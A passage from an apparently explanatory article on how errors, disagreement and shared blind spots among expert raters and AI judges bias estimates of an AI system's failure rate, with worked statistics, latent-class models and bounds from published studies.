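Some errors are careless slips. The answer key for one physics question in Humanity's Last Exam lists −√2 as the ratio of two quantities that can't be negative. The question's writer derived the right expression but made an arithmetic mistake in the last step; the correct answer is 2 − √2. A second expert is unlikely to make the same slip, so taking the majority of several independent answers removes most slips. Having one expert label many items doesn't remove them, as the earlier example with 5% random errors showed.

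Gaps in knowledge are harder to remove. The writer of a chemistry question in the same exam used incorrect molecular masses, so the problem had no solution. An expert who knows the correct values or looks them up will notice, but several experts with the same gap won't. Their errors will lean the same way on items that need the missing knowledge, so adding experts helps only to the extent that they know different things.

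Errors that come from a shared professional habit do not cancel out when averaged across the experts who share it. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that many answer keys are based on a misreading of "constant rate". They treat depreciation and percentage growth as straight lines, although a constant percentage change produces a curve.

Another example, from Ansari and colleagues, is an undergraduate physics question about whether a weakly damped spring can ever return to its resting position sooner than a critically damped one, which has just enough damping to stop it from swinging past. The answer in the key is no, which matches the familiar rule that critical damping is fastest. But the correct answer is yes, because the rule is about settling without overshoot, and a weakly damped spring can reach the resting position sooner and then swing past it.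 A panel of physicists who remembered the rule but forgot its condition would agree with one another and with the key.

Unstated conventions can have the same effect. A CritPt problem about the energy of a magnetic system didn't specify which of two common definitions of spin to use, and the two give answers that differ by a factor of four. Someone who always uses one definition may not notice that the question is incomplete.

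### What these error rates do to an estimate

Let b be the share of items on which the expert reference rejects correct answers, and f the true failure rate. Suppose that the system fails equally often on those items as on the rest, and that its wrong answers never match a wrong key. The earlier bias formula, with a false-alarm rate of b and no misses, then gives

measured failure rate = f + b × (1 − f).

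| Share of items with a faulty reference (b) | Measured rate if 50% really fail | Measured rate if 10% really fail | Measured rate if 1% really fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 52% | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| 16% | 58% | 24.4% | 16.8% |
| 40% | 70% | 46% | 40.6% |

A share of 4% is close to the figure for GPQA Diamond, and 16% is the minimum for SWE-bench Verified. The last row is close to the figure for the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, but is probably too pessimistic even there, because a system can sometimes guess what a flawed question meant.

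The bias, b × (1 − f), grows as the system's failure rate, f, falls. If the share of faulty references, b, is 16%, the bias is 8 percentage points for a system that fails half the time and 16 points for a perfect system, which would appear to fail on 16% of items. A reference that is good enough for comparing weak systems can therefore be useless for measuring strong ones.

All of this error remains after bias correction. If 5% of the items in the running example had a reference of this kind, the corrected estimate would centre on 14.5% instead of the true 10%. With 1,000 expert labels, its 95% interval would run from about 12.9% to 16.1%. In the previous section, experts who overlooked hidden failures lowered the same estimate to 5.9%. A developer needs to know whether the experts are more likely to reject good work or to overlook bad work, and can't tell this from their overall accuracy.

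Qualified people doing routine grading plausibly have error rates closer to GPQA Diamond's than to those of Humanity's Last Exam, though the audits don't test this directly. Even an error rate of 3% or 4% matters if most of the errors go in one direction, because it can shift the estimate by more than the corrected estimate's margin of roughly 1 point in the running example with perfect experts.

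### Errors that nobody detects

An audit can count only the errors its auditors can recognise. FrontierMath, a benchmark of original mathematics problems maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives a sense of how many they can miss. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, which typically take a specialist hours, and sometimes days, to solve. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (October 2025) reports an original estimate that 7% of the problems were faulty, mentions known uncorrected errors in 2%, and uses a cautious assumption of 10% for the error rate.

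Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that by May 2026 an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes the corrected version that followed in June, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Most of these errors had presumably been there from the start, so a bias estimate based on the 10% figure would have allowed for less than a quarter of the faulty problems.

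A common way to save effort is to recheck only disputed labels. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) measured how many errors this misses. In the study, 21 combinations of AI model and instructions voted on each of 12,726 labels for product descriptions, which a program had generated. A human expert reviewed the 1,416 labels that the majority disputed and found 946 wrong. An expert then checked a sample of 400 labels that the majority had accepted and overturned 12. After adjusting for how they had drawn the sample, Scarinci and colleagues estimated an error rate of 2.4% among accepted labels, or about 270 wrong labels. Rechecking only the disputed labels would therefore have missed more than a fifth of the estimated errors.

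Repeated audits can catch some errors that earlier ones missed. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, an expert guided by statistical signals found 16 invalid questions that a previous revision had left in place. But if the original expert, the AI judge and the auditor all share a mistaken belief, no disagreement will prompt a second look, and an auditor who looks anyway will confirm the wrong label.

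## What is being estimated when experts reasonably disagree?

So far, we have assumed that every output has one true label, T, and that an expert who disagrees with it is wrong. On many tasks, though, the grading instructions allow more than one defensible label for some outputs. T has no single value for these indeterminate items, so the experts' bias, mean(H − T), has no single value either. Calling an estimate "unbiased" therefore means little unless we specify the estimand.

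### Wrong labels and indeterminate items

*NL-PAC* (Anahtarci, 2026) gives the example of raters who must label comments as toxic or safe and are shown "That was a brilliant move, genius". A rater who counts sarcastic attacks as toxic will flag it, and one who counts only literal insults will pass it. The instructions don't mention sarcasm, so neither rater has made a mistake. A rater who overlooks an insult in the last line of a comment has made a mistake, and will usually change the label when someone points to the line. Rereading won't settle the disagreement about the sarcastic comment, so someone has to write a rule about sarcasm or decide whose reading counts.

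Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, name two causes of indeterminacy. The instructions may define the property incompletely, as with sarcasm, or the item may lack context that raters need. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026) gives an example of missing context in which the definition requires a certain crowd size but the text doesn't mention the size. The paper also notes that prediction-powered methods address label errors but leave the choice of definition open.

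Disagreement alone doesn't show that an item is indeterminate, because experts also disagree about hard questions that have one right answer. *NUTMEG* (2025) warns that common methods for merging labels make the opposite mistake of treating every departure from the consensus as an error, which erases the views of groups that systematically disagree. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) suggests looking at where the variation comes from. If it comes mostly from some items being harder for everyone, assuming a single truth is defensible. If particular raters read particular items differently, it may be better to report agreement with specific communities of raters. This diagnostic is useful but not conclusive, because a whole community can share a mistake.

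### One set of votes, several failure rates

Suppose that four experts, A to D, label the same 100 outputs and that none of them makes a slip.

| Number of outputs | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 81 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Failures flagged | 17 | 15 | 9 | 7 |

They agree on 86 outputs and split on 14. The failure rate depends on the estimand:

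| Estimand | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Expert A's verdict | 17% |
| Expert D's verdict | 7% |
| Majority verdict, ties count as sound | 9% |
| Majority verdict, ties count as failures | 15% |
| Average over the four experts | 12% |
| Range of defensible labels | 5% to 19% |

The range runs from the 5 outputs that all four experts flag to the 19 that at least one flags. This assumes that both labels are defensible whenever the experts split.

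A bias-corrected estimate centres on whatever the expert anchor represents. Suppose the developer's 100,000 outputs follow the same pattern and the judge flags 11.3% of them, as before. If expert B labels the anchor of 1,000 outputs, the correction is +3.7 points and the estimate centres on 15%. If expert D labels them, the correction is −4.3 points and the estimate centres on 7%. With the best weight on the judge, the margins would be at most about 2.2 and 1.6 points, so the two 95% intervals would typically not overlap. Each estimate is still unbiased relative to the verdict of the expert who labelled the anchor.

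*Counting Under Disagreement* (2026), a study of AI systems that read administrative records, reports an estimate made without any reference labels. The estimate fell inside the corrected interval when the researchers used adjudicated labels as the reference, but outside it when they used one reader's labels.

The tie rule alone moves the majority estimate in the example by 6 points. The developer could avoid ties by dropping one expert, but the estimate would then depend on which one. The majority flags 15% of outputs if C or D is dropped and 9% if A or B is dropped.

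Even the number of experts affects what "the majority" means. If 30% of all qualified experts would flag each output in a set, a single expert chosen at random flags 30% of the outputs on average. The majority of a random panel flags about 22% with three experts and about 10% with nine, while the majority of all qualified experts flags none.

The average over a population of experts needs no tie rule and doesn't change with panel size. A developer can estimate it by sending each output in the anchor to an expert drawn at random from that population. But a precise estimate takes many experts. If A to D were a random sample, their individual rates of 7% to 17% would give a 95% interval for the population average of roughly 4% to 20%. Having each of them label more outputs would hardly narrow that interval.

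Collecting more labels can't show which estimand is right either. Anahtarci proves a version of this for classifiers. Suppose two readings of some yes-or-no instructions differ on a share D of items, and the labels don't reveal which reading was intended. On each of those items, either answer is wrong under one of the readings. The classifier's error rates under the two readings therefore add up to at least D, so one of them is at least D/2, however many labels the classifier learned from. Similarly, any single failure rate for the 100 outputs is at least 7 points from one end of the range of 5% to 19%. Anahtarci measures D using the labels to which a language model assigns enough probability, so the guarantee covers the model's readings and not people's. The bound also depends on how the instructions are worded. In a test on a small Qwen model, one wording gave a positive minimum error and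 a paraphrase gave zero.

### Forced choices hide indeterminacy

To report the range, a developer has to know which outputs are indeterminate. Ordinary labels don't contain that information because raters usually have to pick one answer, even if they think two are reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues compare these forced choices with "response sets", in which raters tick every answer they find reasonable.

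Suppose that 35% of raters call a comment toxic and 65% call it safe. Each rater may find only their chosen answer reasonable. Or 20% may accept only "toxic", 50% only "safe", and the other 30% may accept both and choose at random. Both cases produce the same votes, but the share of raters who would accept "toxic" is 35% in the first and 50% in the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that even unlimited forced-choice ratings can't distinguish such cases unless there is an option for every combination of answers. For a yes-or-no question, it's enough to add "maybe" and tell raters to choose it whenever they find both answers reasonable.

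Response sets let whoever uses the ratings decide what to do with unclear cases. One platform may want to remove every comment that is toxic on at least one reasonable reading, while another may want to remove only those that are toxic on every reasonable reading.

Using forced-choice labels instead of response sets can change which judge a developer chooses. Across 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that judges selected with forced-choice labels performed up to 31% worse than judges selected with response sets. In their toxicity example, Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first and Mistral Small ranked second-last when measured against forced-choice labels. Against response sets, Mistral Small ranked first, and Sonnet's consistency with human decisions was 30% lower.

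That reversal depends on an assumption, because the raters in the toxicity data had made only forced choices and Guerdan and colleagues had to model their response sets. In an earlier version of the analysis, with five judges, they varied the probability that a rater who answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". Sonnet remained the best judge up to a probability of 20% and Mistral Small overtook it at 30%, but the true probability can't be determined from the votes.

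### Fourteen tasks from political science

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated text-classification tasks from 14 published political-science studies, with 100 texts from each. The texts were labelled by 13 language models and the three researchers, who were PhD students trained in political science. In addition, 165 crowdworkers each labelled 20 texts from one task. Everyone working on a task used the same written instructions, called a codebook. The three students didn't practise with the codebooks or discuss difficult cases, because the models would not have had that information. A team that had done both would probably have agreed more often.

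Agreement among the students varied widely across tasks. Krippendorff's alpha, which like Fleiss' kappa is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.87 for spotting negative campaigning to −0.02 for emotive rhetoric. In the seven tasks where the students agreed more, their alpha averaged 0.61, and agreement between the students and every model except the oldest, Mistral 7B, ranged from 0.47 to 0.64. In the other seven tasks, the students' alpha averaged 0.28, and the same models' agreement with them ranged from 0.29 to 0.44. The crowdworkers agreed with the students less than the models did.

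The disagreements tended to fall on the same texts. In the seven tasks with higher agreement, the models matched one student's label about 89% of the time when the other two students agreed, and 66% when they didn't. Five political scientists with doctorates also labelled 20 texts each, from two of the tasks. They agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts where the models agreed, and 60% of the time on texts where the models disagreed. With two possible labels, random labelling would produce 50% agreement.

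Nakamura and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity in the texts and codebooks. Hard texts with one right answer could produce the same pattern, so their codebook experiment is stronger evidence. The new codebook, for a task about references to an adversary's domestic politics, had clearer definitions, explicit rules on what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. All the coders then labelled the same texts again. The students' alpha rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Several recent models came close to that level, but two small models did worse with the longer instructions. The students had written the new rules and already seen the texts, which may explain part of their gain. The crowdworkers who used the new codebook had done neither, and they still disagreed less with one another than those who used the old one.

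Much of the original disagreement on that task was therefore avoidable. But a clearer codebook changes the estimand rather than uncovering a truth that the old one missed. It rules out some readings, and it can rule out the wrong ones. Nakamura and colleagues mention counting a keyword, which anyone can do consistently but which often fails to capture the concept.

Some texts stay ambiguous under any workable codebook, and for these Nakamura and colleagues propose bounds. In terms of failures,

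lowest rate = share of clear failures

highest rate = share of clear failures + share of indeterminate items.

The width of the range is the share of indeterminate items. More labels make the estimates of its two ends more precise but don't narrow the range. To avoid reading every text, the researchers use disagreement among the models to predict which texts are ambiguous, then correct the predictions using a random sample checked by hand, as in prediction-powered inference.

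Nakamura and colleagues tried the method on a study of which countries present climate change as a security issue in UN speeches. They reviewed 200 speech segments and judged 24 (12%) ambiguous. In one, the speaker called climate change a "grave threat to humankind's survival", which resembles the language of existential threat in the study's definition, but didn't suggest that the Security Council should act. They then ran a regression on all 4,525 segments. When they corrected the models' labels against the human majority, the estimates looked much more precise than the bounds. But other defensible labels for the ambiguous segments could reverse the sign of an estimated effect.

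The bounds also depend on human judgment. One of the three researchers made the final decision on which disputed segments were ambiguous, and if that researcher overlooked some, the range would be too narrow. The range also doesn't account for mistakes on items that seemed clear. If the 81 outputs that experts A to D all passed included three failures they all missed, the range should be 8% to 22% instead of 5% to 19%.

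### Pooled labels flatter judges

Researchers often combine several people's ratings into one label, such as the median, and score AI judges against it as if it were the truth. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can make a judge look better than people. Taking the median removes much of the individual raters' noise. The judge is compared with this less noisy label, while the human benchmark is usually how well individual raters agree with one another.

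One of their datasets contains 400 commit messages, the notes that programmers attach to changes in code. Six people rated how well each message explained the reason for the change. On the half of the messages that the raters disagreed about most, GPT-4's agreement with the median human rating (measured by alpha) was 0.63, compared with 0.40 among the humans. When He and colleagues instead compared each human with the median of the other five, human agreement rose to 0.57, and the remaining difference wasn't statistically significant. When they compared GPT-4 with individual raters, it kept a small but significant lead of 0.07.

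Selecting disputed items also makes a judge look misleadingly good beside human raters. The items are chosen because the raters disagreed, so agreement among those raters is bound to be poor, whereas the judge's ratings play no part in the selection. He et al. showed this with summaries of computer code. Where all three raters gave different scores for content, human agreement was close to zero and GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the median was 0.41 to 0.45. They then put a human rater in the judge's place and used the other two raters to pick the disputed summaries. The human "judge" came out ahead by 0.48 on Java code and 0.39 on Python, compared with 0.26 and 0.30 for GPT-4-turbo in the same test.

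Across all items, the best judge from each of the three original studies scored below the matched human benchmark, though the gap was not statistically significant for code readability. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently do better. This doesn't contradict the political-science results, because Nakamura and colleagues compared each model with each student separately, which avoids the pooling problem, and used yes-or-no labels, while He and colleagues used five-point ratings.

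A developer who corrects a judge against an expert panel's median has chosen that median as the estimand. Pooling the experts this way may be sensible, but high agreement between the judge and the median is no evidence that the median was the right choice.

### When the experts' judgment is the standard

For some questions, an estimate relative to experts is the right one. When a magazine measures how often an AI system's drafts break house style, the editor's considered verdict decides whether each draft does, so T equals H by definition and mean(H − T) is zero. The same holds when users say whether they like a chatbot's tone, or when cardiologists say whether a referral letter follows their profession's conventions.

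The word "considered" matters because an editor who overlooks a banned spelling has made a mistake by the editor's own standard. The developer still has to say whose judgment counts. In the summary ratings that Narayanan analysed, the experts' average predicted the crowdworkers' ratings about as badly as the AI judge did, with correlations of 0.01 to 0.07, so hiring experts would not have helped if the crowdworkers' taste had been the standard.

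Experts in the same field can differ nearly as much. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, studied nine experts who scored AI-generated business proposals on qualities such as innovativeness and market size. A small language model with no examples to learn from gave exactly the same score as one expert 34% of the time, and as another only 2% of the time. When Lin and colleagues adapted the model to each expert, adding that expert's stated criteria made the predictions worse for seven of the nine. The model may have been too weak to use the criteria, or the experts, who wrote them after scoring, may not have accurately described how they scored. Either way, a developer who uses an expert's judgment as the standard can't assume that the expert's written criteria will replace it.

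One test of whether this defence covers a question is whether the right label would change if all the experts changed their minds. It would for a question of house style, but not for a security flaw, because an attacker can exploit the program whatever its reviewers think. The hidden failures in the running example are like the security flaw, so they would still be failures even if the panel unanimously judged them sound.

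The experts' verdict is often the best evidence of failure available, but it does not define failure. A defender might answer that it is the only workable definition because T is out of reach. Under that definition, an expert's answer key could never be wrong, yet auditors have found wrong keys by redoing the arithmetic or looking up a molecular mass, without asking whether most experts agreed with them.

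Many safety questions combine fact and judgment. Labeling a chatbot's suggested dose "unsafe", for example, involves both the factual question of whether it would damage a patient's liver and a judgment about whether a small risk of damage is worth the pain relief. Doctors and patients can reasonably disagree about that judgment. When a panel splits over the label, the developer can't tell whether its members disagree about the drug or about acceptable risk. Asking the two questions separately lets the developer check the answers about liver damage against clinical evidence and report the answers about acceptable risk as the opinion of a named group.

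## Can more raters, or a model of their errors, recover the truth?

Adding raters removes errors that differ between raters, but not errors that they share. A statistical model of the raters' errors can sometimes recover the true failure rate, but only if its assumptions about which errors are shared are correct. Without such assumptions, or outside evidence about how often the raters err, their labels are compatible with any failure rate.

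### Nine experts instead of one

Experts in the running example catch 90% of visible failures and 10% of hidden ones, and wrongly flag 1% of sound outputs. Suppose nine such experts label every output in the anchor, and their errors are independent within each kind of output. The developer must then choose a rule for combining the nine labels into one.

| Rule for flagging an output | Visible failures caught | Hidden failures caught | Sound outputs flagged | Estimate centres on |
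|---|---|---|---|---|
| One expert's label | 90% | 10% | 1% | 5.9% |
| Majority of nine | 99.9% | 0.1% | almost 0% | 5.0% |
| At least two of nine | almost 100% | 23% | 0.3% | 6.4% |
| At least one of nine | almost 100% | 61% | 8.6% | 15.8% |

The majority vote lowers the estimate from 5.9% to 5.0%, further from the true 10%. It removes the false alarms from the count, but it also removes nearly all the hidden failures that a single expert would have caught by luck or extra care.

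The usual argument for majority voting is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which says that if voters are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a large enough majority is almost certainly right. The accuracy condition does not hold on hidden failures. Each expert is right about them only 10% of the time, despite being right about 94.1% of all outputs, so a larger panel is more likely to be wrong about them.

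Averaging the nine labels instead of voting would leave the estimate at 5.9% and only narrow its interval. A lower voting threshold catches more hidden failures but adds false alarms. The two kinds of error would balance somewhere between "at least two" and "at least one", but the developer can't find that point without knowing the experts' error rates.

### Correcting the experts for their own errors

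If the developer does know those rates, the Rogan-Gladen formula can correct the experts' flag rate too, as Choi and colleagues show. Using the experts' numbers in place of the judge's gives (5.9 − 1)/(50 − 1), or 10%. This estimate is less precise, because dividing by 0.49 doubles the margin of error, from about 1.7 percentage points to 3.5.

To measure the catch rate, however, the developer needs outputs that really are failures, whatever the experts think of them. With 100 known failures and 100 outputs known to be sound, the variance formula from Choi and colleagues gives a margin of about 5.4 points, so the interval would run from about 5% to 15%. Unlimited further expert labels would still leave a margin of about 4 points, because they don't reduce the uncertainty in the two error rates.

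The known failures must also include the right mix of visible and hidden ones. If they came from user complaints and only a quarter were hidden, the measured catch rate would be 70% and the formula would return 7.1%. If all were visible, the formula would return 5.5%.

Choi and colleagues suggest adjudication, in which more careful experts settle the labels of the known items. This works only if the adjudicators can see what the first experts missed. Suppose nine experts adjudicate by majority vote. Their majority labels nearly all hidden failures as sound, so individual experts appear to catch 90% of failures and wrongly flag 1.5% of sound outputs. With those rates, the formula returns 5.0%, the same figure the majority vote gives.

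### Three raters and no known answers

A different approach estimates the raters' error rates and the failure rate together, from the pattern of agreement alone. Dawid and Skene proposed it in 1979 to estimate patients' true responses from recorded answers, and *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls it a workhorse for combining crowdworkers' labels. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (2020) explains that, with two categories, it reduces to a model Hui and Walter described in 1980, which is now standard for medical tests that have no perfect reference.

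The Dawid–Skene model gives each rater their own catch rate and false-alarm rate. The fitting procedure starts from a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote. It estimates each rater's error rates as if the guess were right, uses those rates to calculate how probable each label is for each item, and repeats the two steps until the estimates barely change.

It may seem impossible to learn error rates without ever seeing a correct answer. What makes it possible is the assumption of conditional independence: if the raters' errors are unrelated, they can agree more often than chance only because they are all responding to the same truth. Call the raters A, B and C, let f be the true failure rate, and let D be a rater's catch rate minus false-alarm rate. Under conditional independence, the covariance between two raters' labels is

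cov(A, B) = f(1 − f) × D_A × D_B,

and likewise for the other two pairs. For three raters together, take each rater's label minus that rater's average, multiply the three numbers, and average the product over all items. This three-way moment M equals

M = f(1 − f)(1 − 2f) × D_A × D_B × D_C.

Squaring M and dividing by the product of the three covariances cancels every D:

M² / (cov(A, B) × cov(A, C) × cov(B, C)) = (1 − 2f)² / (f(1 − f)).

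The developer can calculate the left side from the labels, and the right side depends only on the failure rate, f. The equation has two solutions, f and 1 − f, and the developer can identify the right one by assuming that the raters flag failures more often than sound outputs. Two raters are too few, because their labels provide three independent frequencies and the model has five unknowns. With three raters, there are seven independent frequencies and seven unknowns.

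The method can succeed where correcting against experts fails. Suppose the developer has two AI judges like the one in the running example, whose errors are independent of each other's and of the experts'. With unlimited data, the method recovers the true failure rate of exactly 10% from one expert and the two judges, even though the expert misses half of all failures.

If two of the raters are experts, it goes wrong, because they miss the same hidden failures.

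| Raters | Failure rate by Dawid–Skene | Experts appear to catch | Experts really catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert, two judges | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Two experts, one judge | 6.0% | 83% | 50% |
| Three experts | 5.1% | 89% | 50% |

The experts agree that hidden failures are sound, and the model treats that agreement as evidence about the truth. The developer gets no warning, because the model reproduces the label frequencies perfectly in each row.

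Medical statisticians have studied this problem for decades. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* notes that tests can share errors because they measure the same biomarker, or because every test is worse at detecting mild disease. Mild disease is comparable to the hidden failures discussed here. *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* describes models that allow for such dependence, either with extra terms for particular combinations of tests or with an unobserved factor that affects several tests at once. An analyst has to know which tests depend on one another to use these models well.

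*Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found in simulations that wrongly assuming independence biased the estimated error rates, but much less than treating one imperfect test as the gold standard. The running example partly fits this result. Scored against an expert, the judge appeared to catch 81% of failures and wrongly flag 6.9% of sound outputs. The model with two experts and one judge estimates these rates at 95% and 6.0%, and the true rates are 95% and 2%. The model recovers the judge's catch rate but hardly improves the estimated failure rate, which moves from 5.9% to 6.0%.

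### Weakening the independence assumption

Egami and Shin replace conditional independence with a more plausible assumption. Their method allows raters' errors to be correlated as long as observed features of the item explain the correlation. These features might be a text's length, language or style, or a difficulty score based on how much other AI models disagree about the text.

Suppose every visible failure in the running example is a crash, so the developer can separate programs that crash from programs that run. Among the 95,000 that run, every failure is hidden and the experts err independently, so the developer could in principle calculate from three experts' verdicts that 5,000 fail. But the calculation depends on how often all three experts flag the same program, which would happen for only about 5 of the 95,000. An anchor of 1,000 outputs would usually contain none of those 5.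 The failure rate is identified, meaning that unlimited data would determine it, but no realistic panel could estimate it this way.

Egami and Shin also allow raters to share errors freely within a group, if there are at least three groups and errors are independent between them. The groups might be OpenAI models, Anthropic models, and human annotators who can't see the other labels. In the running example, all the experts would belong to one group, so the developer would need two more groups that don't share their blind spot.

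With three raters, as in the table above, the labels can't provide evidence against the model. A fourth rater provides six restrictions that the data could violate, and in general J raters provide 2^J − 2J − 2. Egami and Shin suggest testing these restrictions and checking whether different subsets of three or more raters lead to the same estimate. They warn that passing such tests doesn't establish independence. In the running example, for instance, the model fitted to three experts predicts that four experts would split two against two on about 4 of 1,000 outputs. The true expected number is about 5, but a sample of 1,000 is too small to detect the difference.

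With nine experts and a much larger sample, the developer would detect the misfit and find a third group of outputs, about 5% of the total, that experts flag about one time in ten. But the developer couldn't tell from the labels whether these outputs are failures that experts usually miss or sound outputs that look slightly suspicious. The failure rate is 10% in the first case and 5% in the second.

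Egami and Shin tested their method on simulated data in which the independence assumption holds by design. With three AI labels per item, its 95% intervals contained the true value in 94.8% of runs, compared with 1.8% for intervals based on the majority vote. With 15 labels, the majority-vote intervals still contained it in only 53.8% of runs.

Egami and Shin then tried the new method on 1,412 real complaints about Chinese officials, where nobody knew whether its assumption held. The regression coefficient they wanted to estimate was −1.04 when they used expert labels for every complaint. Treating a single AI model's labels as correct gave estimates from −1.87 to −0.39, depending on the model. The new method, which combined three models and used no expert labels, gave −0.84. When they resampled the complaints, its 95% intervals contained the expert-based value 86% of the time, compared with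 15% to 57% for the single models. The method therefore recovered most of what the experts would have found, but this comparison could not show whether the experts were right, because their labels were the standard.

### Why any failure rate can fit the labels

*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) proves in one line that, without assumptions that limit how raters share errors, the labels provide no information about the failure rate.

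Suppose that several raters label each item, and call each possible combination of their labels a pattern. With three raters, "flag, flag, pass" is one of eight patterns. Let p(u) be the share of all items with pattern u, q₁(u) its share among real failures, and q₀(u) its share among sound items. Then

p(u) = f × q₁(u) + (1 − f) × q₀(u).

The developer observes only p. Now let both q₁ and q₀ equal p. Whatever value f has between 0 and 1,

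f × p(u) + (1 − f) × p(u) = p(u).

Every failure rate therefore fits the observed labels perfectly. Adding items, raters or repetitions doesn't help, because the argument holds for any finite set of patterns.

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer write about language models, but the proof does not depend on who or what produced the labels, so it applies to nine experts, nine judges or any mixture of the two. It also applies to the developer's 100,000 judge labels and 1,000 expert labels together.

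Assuming that experts are better than chance doesn't determine the failure rate unless one also assumes by how much. The assumption does exclude the case used in the proof, where q₁ equals q₀. In that case raters produce the same patterns for failures and sound items, so their labels are worthless, and nobody believes that about qualified experts. But any failure rate strictly between 0 and 1 still fits if experts are only very slightly informative. Less extreme cases can fit too. For example, experts would flag 5.9% of outputs if half of all outputs were failures and they caught 10.8% of them, with false alarms on 1% of the rest. To rule this out, one has to know that experts catch more failures than that, and one can't learn that from their labels.

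The same problem affects confidence intervals. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer prove that any method that always returns an interval and guarantees 95% coverage without further assumptions must return the whole range from 0 to 100% at least 90% of the time.

### Bounds from outside evidence

A little outside knowledge about the raters narrows the range a lot. Suppose the developer has evidence that experts catch at least a share a of all failures and correctly pass at least a share b of sound outputs. If w is the share that the experts flag, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer show that the true failure rate lies between

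(w + b − 1)/b and w/a,

or between 0 and 1 where these limits fall outside that range. The upper limit holds because the experts' flags include at least a share a of the failures, so there can't be more than w/a of them. The lower limit comes from assuming that the experts catch every failure and raise as many false alarms as b allows.

In the running example w is 5.9%. If experts catch at least 40% of failures and wrongly flag at most 2% of sound outputs, the failure rate lies between (0.059 − 0.02)/0.98 = 4.0% and 0.059/0.4 = 14.8%. This range contains the true 10%, unlike the bias-corrected interval of 4.2% to 7.6%. It allows for any pattern of shared errors. With yes-or-no labels, no method could narrow it without more information. Accounting for sampling error in the 5.9% widens the range to roughly 2% to 19%.

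The two limits depend on different evidence. The upper limit uses only the catch rate, so better evidence about false alarms would not change it. A developer who is mainly worried about overlooked failures should therefore focus on showing that experts catch a decent share of them. Raising the guaranteed catch rate from 40% to 50% would lower the upper limit to 11.8%.

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer applied the bounds to 1,000 chatbot responses, of which 65% were toxic according to adjudicated expert labels. Using the measured error rates of GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 as the minimum levels of accuracy, they bounded the toxic share between 50% and 71%. Recording only how many models flagged each response, not which ones, widened the range to 35% to 73%, because GPT-4 caught 80% of toxic responses and Claude-2 only 35%. The data also include three human annotators, who caught 79% to 86% of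 toxic responses and wrongly flagged 7% to 20% of the others. Applying the same formula to them gives 54% to 68%. All these ranges contain 65%, but calculating them required the expert labels to measure the raters' accuracy.

### How much error do AI judges share?

The toxicity data show that real judges' errors are far from independent. All three models missed the same 14.2% of the toxic responses and flagged the same 4.3% of the harmless ones. If their errors had been independent, those figures would have been about 4.5% and 0.3%.

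Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. They had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority label of 100 human annotators served as the correct answer. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where independence would predict fewer than one. Kohli summarises such sharing with a formula from survey sampling:

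effective votes = number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation between their errors).

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. By the formula, adding more similar judges can never raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, barely better than its best member at 71.8%. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same error rates would have reached 94%. The Dawid–Skene model did slightly worse than the plain majority, at 70.7%. Across four datasets, neither Dawid–Skene nor a vote weighted by each judge's measured accuracy closed more than about 11% of the gap between the majority's accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent judges. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more correlated.

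Many of these sentence pairs have more than one defensible label, so some of the "errors" may be readings that the models share and most annotators don't. Such readings can't be the whole explanation, because the judges were worth only 2.0 votes on RewardBench, where they choose the better of two answers and the right choice is less often disputed.

Similarly, the 21 combinations of model and instructions that Scarinci and colleagues used to check product labels were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so a new family added more information than a new prompt. By the same formula, the nine experts in the running example would be worth only 1.4 votes, because their errors have a correlation of 0.68, higher than any of these averages.

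Better judges aren't necessarily more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports that ten judges built from five small open-weight models had an average error correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to 3.5 independent votes. Three frontier models from different companies, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as chance would predict. Combining frontier and open-weight judges gave the most independent evidence, equivalent to 3.8 votes from 11 judges. This count measures independence rather than accuracy, and the majority vote of the three frontier judges alone was more accurate than that of the combined panel (93.3% against 91.5%).

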